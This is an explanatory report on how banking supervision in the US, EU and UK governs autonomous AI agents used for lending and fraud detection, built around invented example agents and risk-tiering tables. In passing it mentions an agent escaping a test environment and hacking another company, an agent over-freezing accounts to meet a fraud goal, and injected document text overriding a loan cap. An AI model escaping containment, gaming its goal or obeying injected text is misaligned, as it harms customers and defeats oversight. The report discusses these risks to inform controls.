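# How banking rules slow and shape the use of autonomous AI agents

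## Banks, their supervisors and AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system, usually built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text), that chooses and carries out steps to reach a goal, using tools such as databases, payment systems and messages. Banks want agents to grant loans, make payments, watch for fraud and trade. Before a bank can give an agent access to customers' money, it has to satisfy its own risk staff and, ultimately, the public authorities that supervise it. In the United States, those authorities work largely from guidance on model risk, the harm from relying on faulty calculations. In the European Union, the main texts are the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Much of this guidance and law developed around software that calculates and people who decide, but an agent does some of both.

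### What an agent does that a score or a chatbot does not

Banks have used AI for prediction for years. In credit scoring, the typical case, a model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and a loan officer or a fixed rule then decides whether to lend. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, produces text, images or code for a person to use. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, distinguishes agentic AI from both in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft describes agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of many tasks.

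A hypothetical large bank with customers in the euro area and the United States uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 applications a day for consumer loans of up to €20,000. The agent reads each applicant's uploaded payslips and bank statements, extracts income and debts, and sends those figures to the bank's statistical credit-scoring model, which returns a score. If a payslip is missing or two documents conflict, the agent chooses whether to write to the applicant, search another database or reject the application. The agent makes the final lending decision and, if it approves the application, pays out the loan. The bank rents the agent's language model from an outside company through a cloud service.

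In this chain, the credit score can be calculated correctly and the loan decision can still be wrong because the agent misread the payslip used for the score. Nobody checks for such errors before the money is paid out unless the bank assigns someone to do it. If the agent approved every application at the maximum amount, it would pay out €40 million a day. An error in 1% of applications would affect 20 people a day.

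The same invented bank has an agent that freezes accounts for suspected fraud. The agent doesn't lend or pay out money, but a wrong freeze cuts an honest customer off from wages and rent money, and failing to freeze an account may let a thief empty it.

The real systems in the Financial Stability Board's draft resemble these two but are less autonomous. A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small firms' documents and drafts the credit proposal. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with more than 80% accuracy, which is workable as long as a credit approver reads the draft and decides. An agent that approved and paid out loans by itself would carry the remaining errors into the loans.

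A large international bank, whose systems already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, spent three months building an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for catching them. Human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. Supervisors call this arrangement a human in the loop, as opposed to a human on the loop, who watches the system work and can step in. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and it helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. It is unclear how much of that fall is due to the agent, because the comparison is between two periods at one bank that was presumably changing other things as well. The agent also only proposes rules, so the result is weak evidence about a system that freezes accounts on its own.

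The changes the Board made when it finished its guidance on 15 October 2026 show why supervisors care so much about human approval. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, the Board now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek that approval. It also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and instead asks firms to recognise that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". For instance, an agent told to reduce fraud losses might freeze far more accounts than any analyst would, because a frozen account can't lose money to fraud. Policymakers also had in mind an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

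The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, makes a related point in the framework that it gave its examiners in November 2026. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, it notes, could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. (The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, the US government's official term since an executive order of autumn 2026. The term does not imply superhuman ability.)

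### Law, guidance, examination and enforcement

Bank supervision takes several forms, some more binding than others. Banks must follow statutes and the regulations that agencies adopt under them. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published view of good practice, but is not itself law. Examiners, who work for the regulator, inspect what the bank actually does and report what they find wrong. The regulator can use enforcement to compel the bank to change.

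Three texts matter most for agents, one of them guidance and two of them law.

US model risk guidance is meant to keep banks from losing money, misreporting their accounts or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. A model here is a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. The Federal Reserve issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 of 2011.

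The EU adopted the AI Act to prevent AI systems from harming people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it lists as high-risk, including systems that judge a person's creditworthiness.

DORA, which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025, is meant to keep cyberattacks, software failures and supplier problems from bringing down financial services. Under DORA, the company that rents out the loan agent's language model is an ICT third-party provider, an outside firm that supplies digital services to a financial one.

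The three US agencies state in SR 26-2 that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank may therefore depart from the guidance, but it could still face action if its management of model risk is poor enough to lead to such violations or practices.

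Two of the agencies have just changed how bad a bank's practice must be to count as "unsafe or unsound". The phrase comes from the main US enforcement statute, which, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out, never defined it. The OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, defined it in a joint rule on 27 August 2026. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already done material harm to the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to do such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A mere possibility is not enough. Harm means losses or other damage to such things as capital, earnings and liquidity, and a bad reputation alone does not count.

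Most communication between examiners and banks happens below that level. An examiner's formal finding is a "matter requiring attention", or MRA. An examiner can issue an MRA for an imprudent practice on a weaker forecast of harm, if the practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm under present or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An actual violation of a banking or banking-related law is also enough by itself. For anything less, the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides whether to act on it. The agencies set the threshold of material harm lower as the risks of a bank's size, complexity and activities rise.

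This affects the two invented agents differently. Thin paperwork on the loan agent would probably lead to an observation, because the OCC wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. If a fault made the agent approve bad loans, at up to €40 million a day, it could warrant an MRA fairly quickly, depending on the bank's size. An MRA would be harder to justify for the fraud agent. Wrongful account freezes harm customers but have little effect on the bank's capital or earnings, so an examiner would usually need to show that the freezes broke a law.

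Opinion is divided on whether this is an improvement. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that examiners had too much discretion and that MRAs, though informal, often work as mandates in practice. On that view, the old system let an examiner's preferences slow a project without any legal basis. The opposing worry is that an agent's weaknesses tend to appear first as gaps in process and documentation, which now carry less weight. The OCC responds that the MRA standard still lets examiners act on risks before they cause losses. There has been little time to find out, since the rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Cooley, a law firm, forecasts in *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* that examiners will issue fewer MRAs and escalate fewer of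 them to enforcement. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. Supervisors assess each bank regularly, inspect it on site, and can issue binding decisions, such as requiring it to hold more capital or restrict a line of business.

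### The three lines of defence

Supervisors see only a fraction of what a bank does, so they rely on its internal checks. Large banks commonly arrange these as three lines of defence. The first is the business unit that uses a system and is responsible for its risk, which for the loan agent is the consumer lending department. The second is risk control, which reviews what the business wants to do. It includes compliance staff and the people who validate models by critically reviewing whether they are soundly built and perform as expected. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs.

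The US agencies do not insist on this arrangement. In SR 26-2 they write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. They describe internal audit's usual role as assessing whether risk management is rigorous, without repeating the validation. They do ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be objective about it, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

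### Gates and brakes

Bankers and regulators often argue about whether rules "slow down" AI, a phrase that conflates gates and brakes. A gate is a check that a system must pass before or during use, and that can block or stop the system. A brake is anything that delays or narrows deployment, whether or not it makes the system safer. Most gates are also brakes because passing them takes time, but many brakes involve no such check.

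According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC corrected misinterpretations of its guidance by telling community banks that they need not validate their models every year. Examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, if the interval suited the bank's risks. A bank that had validated annually because it misread the guidance was slowed by the extra work. That work also served as a check on the model only if the bank responded to a bad result by withdrawing the model or limiting its use, rather than just filing the result.

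Gates can also operate while a system runs. The bank could cap the fraud agent's freezes per hour and have software block any more until an analyst approves them. The human-approval triggers in the Financial Stability Board's final guidance would work the same way, provided that the agent cannot bypass them. A committee that has the power to refuse agents but has never used it is harder to judge, because every agent it saw may have been sound or nobody may have looked closely.

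### Four questions to put to a rule

Someone who has to approve an AI agent, or judge whether colleagues were right to approve one, needs to ask four questions about each rule.

1. Does it cover the agent? A footnote in SR 26-2 leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope, while the loan agent's statistical credit score remains a model under the guidance. One part of the system can fall inside a rule and the rest outside it.
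2. Does it find faults? A reviewer can confirm that every required document exists while the agent goes on misreading payslips.
3. Can someone refuse? There has to be a person, or a control that a person has set, with the power to keep the agent out of use or to take it out.
4. Does it follow the activity if that moves to another firm? A nonbank, meaning a company that offers financial services without a bank's licence or a bank's level of supervision, could run the same loan agent for the same borrowers.

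Rules and guidance differ in whether they address agents, which firms they cover and how much force they have. The Financial Stability Board's guidance addresses agents directly and covers all types of financial firms, including nonbanks, but it is not binding. The OCC wrote its November framework with agents in mind, but it establishes no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner who objects to a bank's loan agent must therefore still base the objection on a violation of law or material financial harm. A matter requiring attention (MRA) carries far more weight with a bank's management, but the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only to the banks they supervise.

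## Deciding whether an agent falls under model risk guidance

When the loan agent reaches the bank's risk staff, they must first decide which parts of it are models. A large US bank usually lists each model in an inventory and has people who did not build it review it before use. Software that isn't a model goes through a separate process that the bank largely designs itself. This classification therefore determines who examines the agent and how closely. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC changed which software counts as a model when they replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

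### What SR 11-7 was for

Before 2011, US guidance on models concentrated on validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to most bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, extended the guidance to how banks build, use and govern models. The agencies explained that banks were applying models to more complex products and for more ambitious purposes, such as measuring risk across a whole firm, and that changes in capital rules had spurred some of this.

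*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, ties the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, and too few people inside the banks were independent enough to say so. The article calls weak model governance a significant cause of the losses. That is plausible, though the article doesn't estimate what share of the losses it caused.

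The agencies saw two main ways a model can cause harm. It can contain errors, or people can misuse a sound model. For example, a credit score built on the records of salaried employees may predict their defaults well but predict poorly when a bank applies it to freelancers.

The guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method, system or approach that used "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be entirely qualitative, even expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. More qualitative approaches were outside the guidance, but according to a footnote, banks should still put them through "a rigorous control process".

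The loan agent's credit score would clearly have been a model under this definition. The language model would have been a doubtful case, because it copies figures from a payslip and doesn't estimate them, and a letter asking an applicant for a missing page isn't a quantitative estimate. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, the 2011 text predates generative AI, so banks that wanted to fit a chatbot or an agent into it had to improvise.

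### How guidance came to bind

SR 11-7 was never law, and the Federal Reserve has said that such letters are not binding. But SR 11-7 also said that "all banks should ensure" that their policies were consistent with its principles and with supervisory expectations. An examiner could compare a bank's practice with the text line by line and raise any gap as a finding. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest banks, so those banks had reason to close gaps before examiners reported them.

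In 2019, Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not submitted SR 11-7, and GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that it should have. GAO found that the letter was an agency statement that set policy for the future, and that the Act's exception for internal agency procedure did not apply because the letter had "a substantial impact on the regulated community". It reasoned that underwriting and capital decisions are at the core of a bank's business, and that the letter could lead banks to change how they make them.

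In its opinion, the GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was non-binding but held that Congress should have received it anyway. The American Banker article overstates this by describing the opinion as a finding that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label. The GAO worked from the text of the letter and earlier legal opinions and did not study examination records, so its opinion is good evidence that the letter was written in a way that would change banks' behaviour, but weaker evidence of how strictly examiners applied it.

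Critics of the guidance say that examiners applied it very strictly. One complaint is that examiners took "a rigorous control process," a phrase in the footnote on qualitative approaches, to mean compliance with the guidance itself, so banks had to run tools that were not models through the full procedure. If so, the footnote in effect extended the guidance to tools that lay outside it. This history matters for agents because SR 26-2 also has a footnote about what lies outside it.

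### What the agencies changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 guidance did. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies added the word "complex" and dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories. They also excluded simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets, as well as fixed rules and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies meant to cover fewer systems and to reassure banks that had been unsure whether a given tool triggered the full procedure.

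The agencies' 2011 guidance described model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies, changes this to "adverse financial consequences". If the fraud agent's faulty scores mainly froze honest customers' accounts, they could therefore be treated as a minor model risk.

The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but smaller banks are not exempt. The guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex enough to create significant exposure to model risk, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, states that the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to those limits. For example,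 a $10 billion bank that let an agent decide 2,000 loans a day based on a statistical score would find it hard to argue that the guidance was irrelevant to it.

For models that are in scope, the agencies want banks to match their effort to the model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on its output. For an immaterial model, a bank may limit itself to listing it, monitoring it and watching for when it becomes material. The loan agent's credit score influences up to €40 million of lending a day, so its exposure alone warrants the more rigorous treatment.

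The consequences of ignoring the guidance have weakened most. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could cite a bank for departing from the text, but under SR 26-2 a departure alone is no longer enough. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

In footnote 3, the agencies say that generative and agentic AI models are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" what controls it puts on any tool, process or system that the document doesn't cover. They also confirm that the principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the machine-learning systems that banks have used for years to score card payments for fraud still count as models.

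### Taking the loan agent apart

Applied to the loan agent, the definition and the footnote sort its parts as follows.

| Part of the loan agent | Position under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads payslips and bank statements | Outside | It is generative AI |
| Statistical credit score | Inside | It estimates the risk of default from data by a statistical method |
| Cap of €20,000 per loan, built into the payment software | Outside | It is a fixed rule |
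| Agent that chooses the next step, decides and pays out | Outside | It is agentic AI |

Classifying an agent is harder than the table suggests, because its parts pass work to one another and the bank has to decide whose review covers each handover.

If an applicant's payslip shows €2,400 for the month and €24,000 for the year to date, the language model might enter €24,000 as monthly income. The credit score would then rate the applicant as a very safe borrower, which is correct for someone earning that much. A reviewer who tests the score on clean historical data will find nothing wrong with it. SR 26-2 gives that reviewer grounds to examine where the figures came from, since the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk and include a critical assessment of inputs in testing. The bank must decide whether the review of the score begins with the figures it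 receives or with the documents they came from. If it begins with the figures, someone outside the model risk team has to be responsible for checking how the language model reads documents, and the bank should record who that is.

The bank built its score for loan officers, who saw the number and then used their judgement. Replacing the officers with an agent looks like extending the model beyond its original application, even if the score's code stays the same. According to SR 26-2, sound practice for such an extension includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. Suppose that officers used to turn down 5 in every 100 applicants whom the score had passed, because their documents looked forged. Those applicants never received loans, so they never defaulted, and the score's good record partly reflects the officers' judgement. An agent that accepts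 everyone the score passes will lend to the kind of applicants missing from that record. The bank has to decide whether the old validation still holds, and in this case it probably doesn't.

How to classify the loan cap depends on where the bank puts it. A check in the payment software that blocks any loan above €20,000 is a fixed rule, not a model. If the bank instead writes the cap into the language model's instructions, the cap becomes part of the agent's behaviour. The model would normally follow that instruction, but it might not if an applicant's uploaded document contained text that interfered with that instruction, by accident or by design. A bank that wants to rely on the cap as a gate has to put it somewhere the agent can't change or bypass it.

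Some fixed rules also rest on statistics. A bank might reject anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income because its past data show defaults climbing above that level. The agencies exclude "deterministic rule-based processes and software", but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind the design or use. The grammar isn't clear on whether that condition applies to the rules or only to the software. Orrick lists rule-based processes as a separate exclusion, which would put the 40% rule outside the guidance. On the other reading, a rule derived from statistical work on defaults could still fall under the guidance if it was complex enough. It is safer to review such a rule along with the score, since the two usually depend on the same data.

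If the bank replaced its statistical score with the language model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default, the output would still be a quantitative estimate and would matter just as much to the bank. But footnote 3 would exclude it from the guidance because the method is generative AI. A bank could thus remove its most important credit calculation from model risk guidance by replacing a well-understood method with one that is harder to explain and test. Nothing in SR 26-2 suggests that the agencies wanted this.

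A bank might go further and argue that a score becomes part of an "agentic AI model" once an agent uses it. The definition of a model does not mention agents, and the footnote does not specify where an agentic system ends. But the footnote's last sentence is a reason to reject the argument, because it keeps traditional statistical models in scope and makes no exception for those whose output an agent uses. If the argument were accepted, any bank could move a model out of scope by connecting an agent to it.

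The parts of the fraud agent divide in much the same way. The guidance covers a machine-learning score that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent. It does not cover a software-enforced limit on freezes per hour, or the agent that reads the score and the customer's messages and decides to freeze the account.

Even if parts of an agent fall outside the guidance, the bank can treat the whole agent as a model and send it through the existing procedure. One team then sees how all the parts connect, but its members may have trained on numerical forecasts and have no established method for judging a system that writes letters and chooses its own next step. Alternatively, the model risk team can review the score while technology and operational risk staff review the agent. This makes better use of expertise, but both reviews can miss an error like the misread payslip, even if each is competent.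 A bank that splits the work therefore needs at least one test that follows complete applications from the uploaded document to the payment.

The OCC has since moved part of the way towards the first option. In a footnote to the framework it gave its examiners in November, the OCC (2026) states that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework still includes a component on model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of the April principles "may be instructive" for agents, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to factors such as how fast the system changes and how much its outputs vary from run to run.

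### A brake released, or a duty moved

Bankers and commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. Some see it mainly as relief. The OCC (2026) announced the new guidance as one of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden". The American Banker article on unanswered questions reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The article is otherwise critical of the agencies, but it agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and was slowing careful deployment.

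Others hold that banks must still control agents, but under their general risk management instead of model risk guidance. Chris Stanley takes this view in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, calling the footnote "not a reprieve". He argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them. He says a bank can't fully validate a system before release if the vendor keeps updating it and users keep finding new uses for it. He also sees a risk in not using AI, since a bank that can't deploy defensive tools because its validation process was built for accounting models is more exposed to attackers who use AI freely.

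Stanley's explanation of the agencies' motive fits what they wrote about novelty, but it doesn't fully explain where they drew the line. He includes fraud detection models among the systems that adapt as threats change, yet fraud models that are neither generative nor agentic remain in scope. And if full validation is impossible, that is a reason for a different kind of check, which SR 26-2 doesn't provide. The other American Banker article makes this objection too, arguing that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit but that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. It cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which close to three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years and only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies in general, and banks may well be better prepared because of their long experience with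 risk control. Still, the footnote relies on each bank's own governance, so the safety of the exclusion depends on how good that governance is.

Examiners' actions since April favour the view that the duty has moved. By June they had begun to ask banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had tools for making sure that such systems operate safely.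 In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

However, an examiner's question doesn't oblige a bank to have a good answer. An examiner who finds that a bank has no controls on its loan agent can't cite footnote 3 as the breach, and must instead show a violation of law or financial harm, which may be hard for a small agent. The duty has moved, as Stanley says, but it has also become harder to enforce, so banks will feel less constrained in using many agents.

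The release may have a larger effect in practice than on paper. SR 11-7's definition of a model hardly fit a language model, so on a strict reading the agencies removed little from the guidance's scope. But critics and defenders of the change both suggest that examiners and cautious banks had been stretching the old text to cover such tools. If so, the footnote removed a real obstacle, even though it was never quite a rule.

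According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap their new limits on supervisory criticism, citing AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

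### The request for information that has yet to appear

The agencies presented the exclusion as one step in a longer process. When they issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. After banks, vendors and the public replied, the agencies could decide what guidance, if any, agents needed.

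As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, the agencies do not appear to have issued it, so there are no replies to weigh. On 11 September, they and the credit union regulator did seek comment on proposed guidance about outside suppliers (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)), and in November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)). That proposal matters to the loan agent because the bank rents the agent's language model, but it does not settle whether the agent is a model.

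The delay weakens one of the more hopeful interpretations of footnote 3. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, described the exclusion as "not a retreat" but a window in which the industry could influence what came next. That made sense in April. Since then, state regulators have published their examination questions and the OCC has given its examiners a framework, and banks are already adapting to both. When the request comes, banks will be commenting on a practice that has partly formed without them.

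### The wider definition in the United Kingdom

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, borrowed much of SR 11-7's definition of a model. SR 11-7 required a model to produce quantitative estimates, but the PRA's definition also allows qualitative output. The definition is in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which appeared in May 2023 and took effect on 17 May 2024.

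That change affects the loan agent because a language model is a statistical method that turns input data into output, and it no longer falls outside the definition just because its output is text. The 2023 statement also has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI. A UK bank would therefore struggle to keep the document reader off its model inventory. It could still argue that the complete agent, which combines a language model with ordinary software and access to payment systems, is not itself a model. It might reasonably list the language model as the model and treat the agent as one of that model's uses.

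Under SR 26-2, fixed rules are not models. The PRA agrees that they may not be, but it asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to complex rules that have a material bearing on business decisions. A single loan cap is too simple to need this, but a set of several hundred interacting rules that decides which applications the agent may approve would probably qualify.

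The UK statement, SS1/23, covers a narrower set of firms. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own internal models. A bank of any size without that permission is outside the statement's formal scope, even if it runs an agent just like the one described here. Like its US counterparts, SS1/23 sets expectations, not rules. But the PRA did not give the US assurance that non-compliance will bring no supervisory criticism, so a UK supervisor can still treat a poorly controlled language model as a failure of model risk management. Before relying on these details, a bank should check whether the PRA has amended the 2023 text.

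## Ranking an agent by the harm it could do

Once a bank knows which team will review an agent, it has to decide how thorough the review should be, usually by sorting its systems into tiers. A system in a high tier might get independent testing, tight limits and close human oversight, while one in a low tier might get little more than an entry in the inventory. A wrong tier affects every later check. The ranking in SR 26-2 applies only to what the guidance defines as a model, so it doesn't determine how strictly a bank should treat the loan agent as a whole. The OCC took up that question in the framework it gave its examiners on 4 November 2026.

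### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC issued the framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54. It covers banks' everyday uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, so it applies to both invented agents. The framework groups sixteen components, each an area of control that an examiner may look at, under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

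| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls (in the loop or on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
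| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls (in the loop or on the loop); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

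The ranking depends on the first component, because nobody can rank an agent without a list of what it is able to do. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may write down before deployment what an agent is and is not for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the loan agent, the list might allow it to write to applicants, search two named databases and pay up to €20,000 into an account in the applicant's name.

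Several of the other components look different for an agent than for a credit score. Data governance extends to data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. An agent's permissions and tools may count as part of the bank's attack surface, the points through which an intruder could do damage. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, since a loan agent that is right 99% of the time could still approve every forged payslip it sees. Operational resilience also covers outsiders' agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's AI assistant requesting a transfer.

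The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Bad loans that an agent approves are credit risk, and a wrongful freeze that breaks a law is compliance risk. Banks don't have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is willing to accept) for AI, though a board may choose to, and they don't have to add up their AI risk across categories. This spares them a good deal of paperwork, but if thirty agents in different departments run on the same language model, a fault in that model could affect them all at once, and ranking each agent separately will not show that. The OCC does say that banks may weigh interdependencies and report concentrations to management.

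### Consequence before sophistication

Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may rank an agent by those consequences, how much agency people have transferred to it, and how closely they oversee it. The ranking does not have to depend on technical sophistication, so in the OCC's example, a simple agent that starts transactions could rank higher than a sophisticated drafting tool.

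Model risk teams could easily rank agents by complexity, because in validation a complicated method takes more work to check than a simple one. Ranking agents by potential harm corrects that habit, but it is harder than it looks. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions, and interdependencies. Explainability and provenance (where the system and its data came from) depend heavily on the technology, and a simple system tends to do well on both, even if it could do a lot of harm.

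Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) and takes the average. A rules-based agent that pays suppliers' invoices might score 3 on consequence, reversibility, impact and autonomy, 2 on permissions, and 1 on the other four, for an average of 2.0. An internal drafting tool built on the newest language model might score 3 on explainability and provenance, 2 on data sensitivity and interdependencies, and 1 on the other five, for an average of about 1.7. The averages are close, although the payment agent could empty an account and the drafting tool could do little worse than produce a bad memo. A bank that wants to follow the OCC's principle would do better to rank systems by consequence, agency and oversight, and use the technical factors to choose the controls.

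### The three systems side by side

The OCC ends the framework with a tiering method and a set of tier definitions, and labels both illustrative, so a bank can define its own three or five tiers without departing from any requirement. How the bank ranks its systems matters more than what it calls the tiers. The table compares the loan agent and the fraud agent with a third invented system, an assistant that drafts internal memos from the bank's policy manuals.

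| Factor | Loan agent | Fraud agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Partial: borrowers still owe the money, but fraudsters won't repay it | Partial: an analyst can lift a freeze, but a missed rent payment stays missed | Full: staff can delete a draft |
| Financial impact on the bank | Up to €40 million paid out a day | Small for wrong freezes, larger for thefts it misses | Some staff time |
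| Customer impact | Wrong refusals, unaffordable loans | Loss of access to wages and savings | None directly |
| Permissions | Write to applicants, decide, pay out | Freeze accounts | Read manuals, write drafts |
| Data sensitivity | High: payslips and bank statements | High: transactions and messages | Low: internal policies |
| Rank | High | High | Low |

The fraud agent's rank is the most open to dispute. It belongs in the top tier because the OCC's factors include the effect on customers, and the agent acts faster than any analyst could. If it wrongly froze 3,000 accounts overnight, those customers would wake up unable to use the money in them. A ranking based mainly on the bank's own losses would put the agent in the middle, since a wrong freeze costs the bank little. The high rank also doesn't guarantee easy enforcement, since an examiner could agree with it and still have trouble issuing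 an MRA about the agent.

All three ranks would change with a change of permission, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

For the loan agent, the permission to pay out matters most. If a member of staff had to release each payment, the agent's approvals would become proposals and its rank could fall to the middle. Its refusals would still take effect without review, because rejected applicants never reach the person who releases payments. The bank would need to have someone review refusals too before it could claim a lower rank on customer impact. Reducing the cap from €20,000 to €1,000 would cut the maximum daily payout to €2 million but leave the agent just as autonomous. Letting the agent pay into accounts that the bank hasn't matched to the applicant would make it considerably more dangerous, since a doctored document could then redirect the loan to a thief.

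The fraud agent would rank lower if it could only hold a single suspicious payment for a few hours, since the customer could still buy food and pay the rent from the same account. It would rank higher if it could close accounts or send money back to whoever had paid it in, because an analyst couldn't easily undo either.

The drafting assistant would move up from the bottom tier once it could open customer files, even if it still only wrote drafts. It would move up again if it were allowed to send what it wrote.

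### A ranking that nobody has to follow

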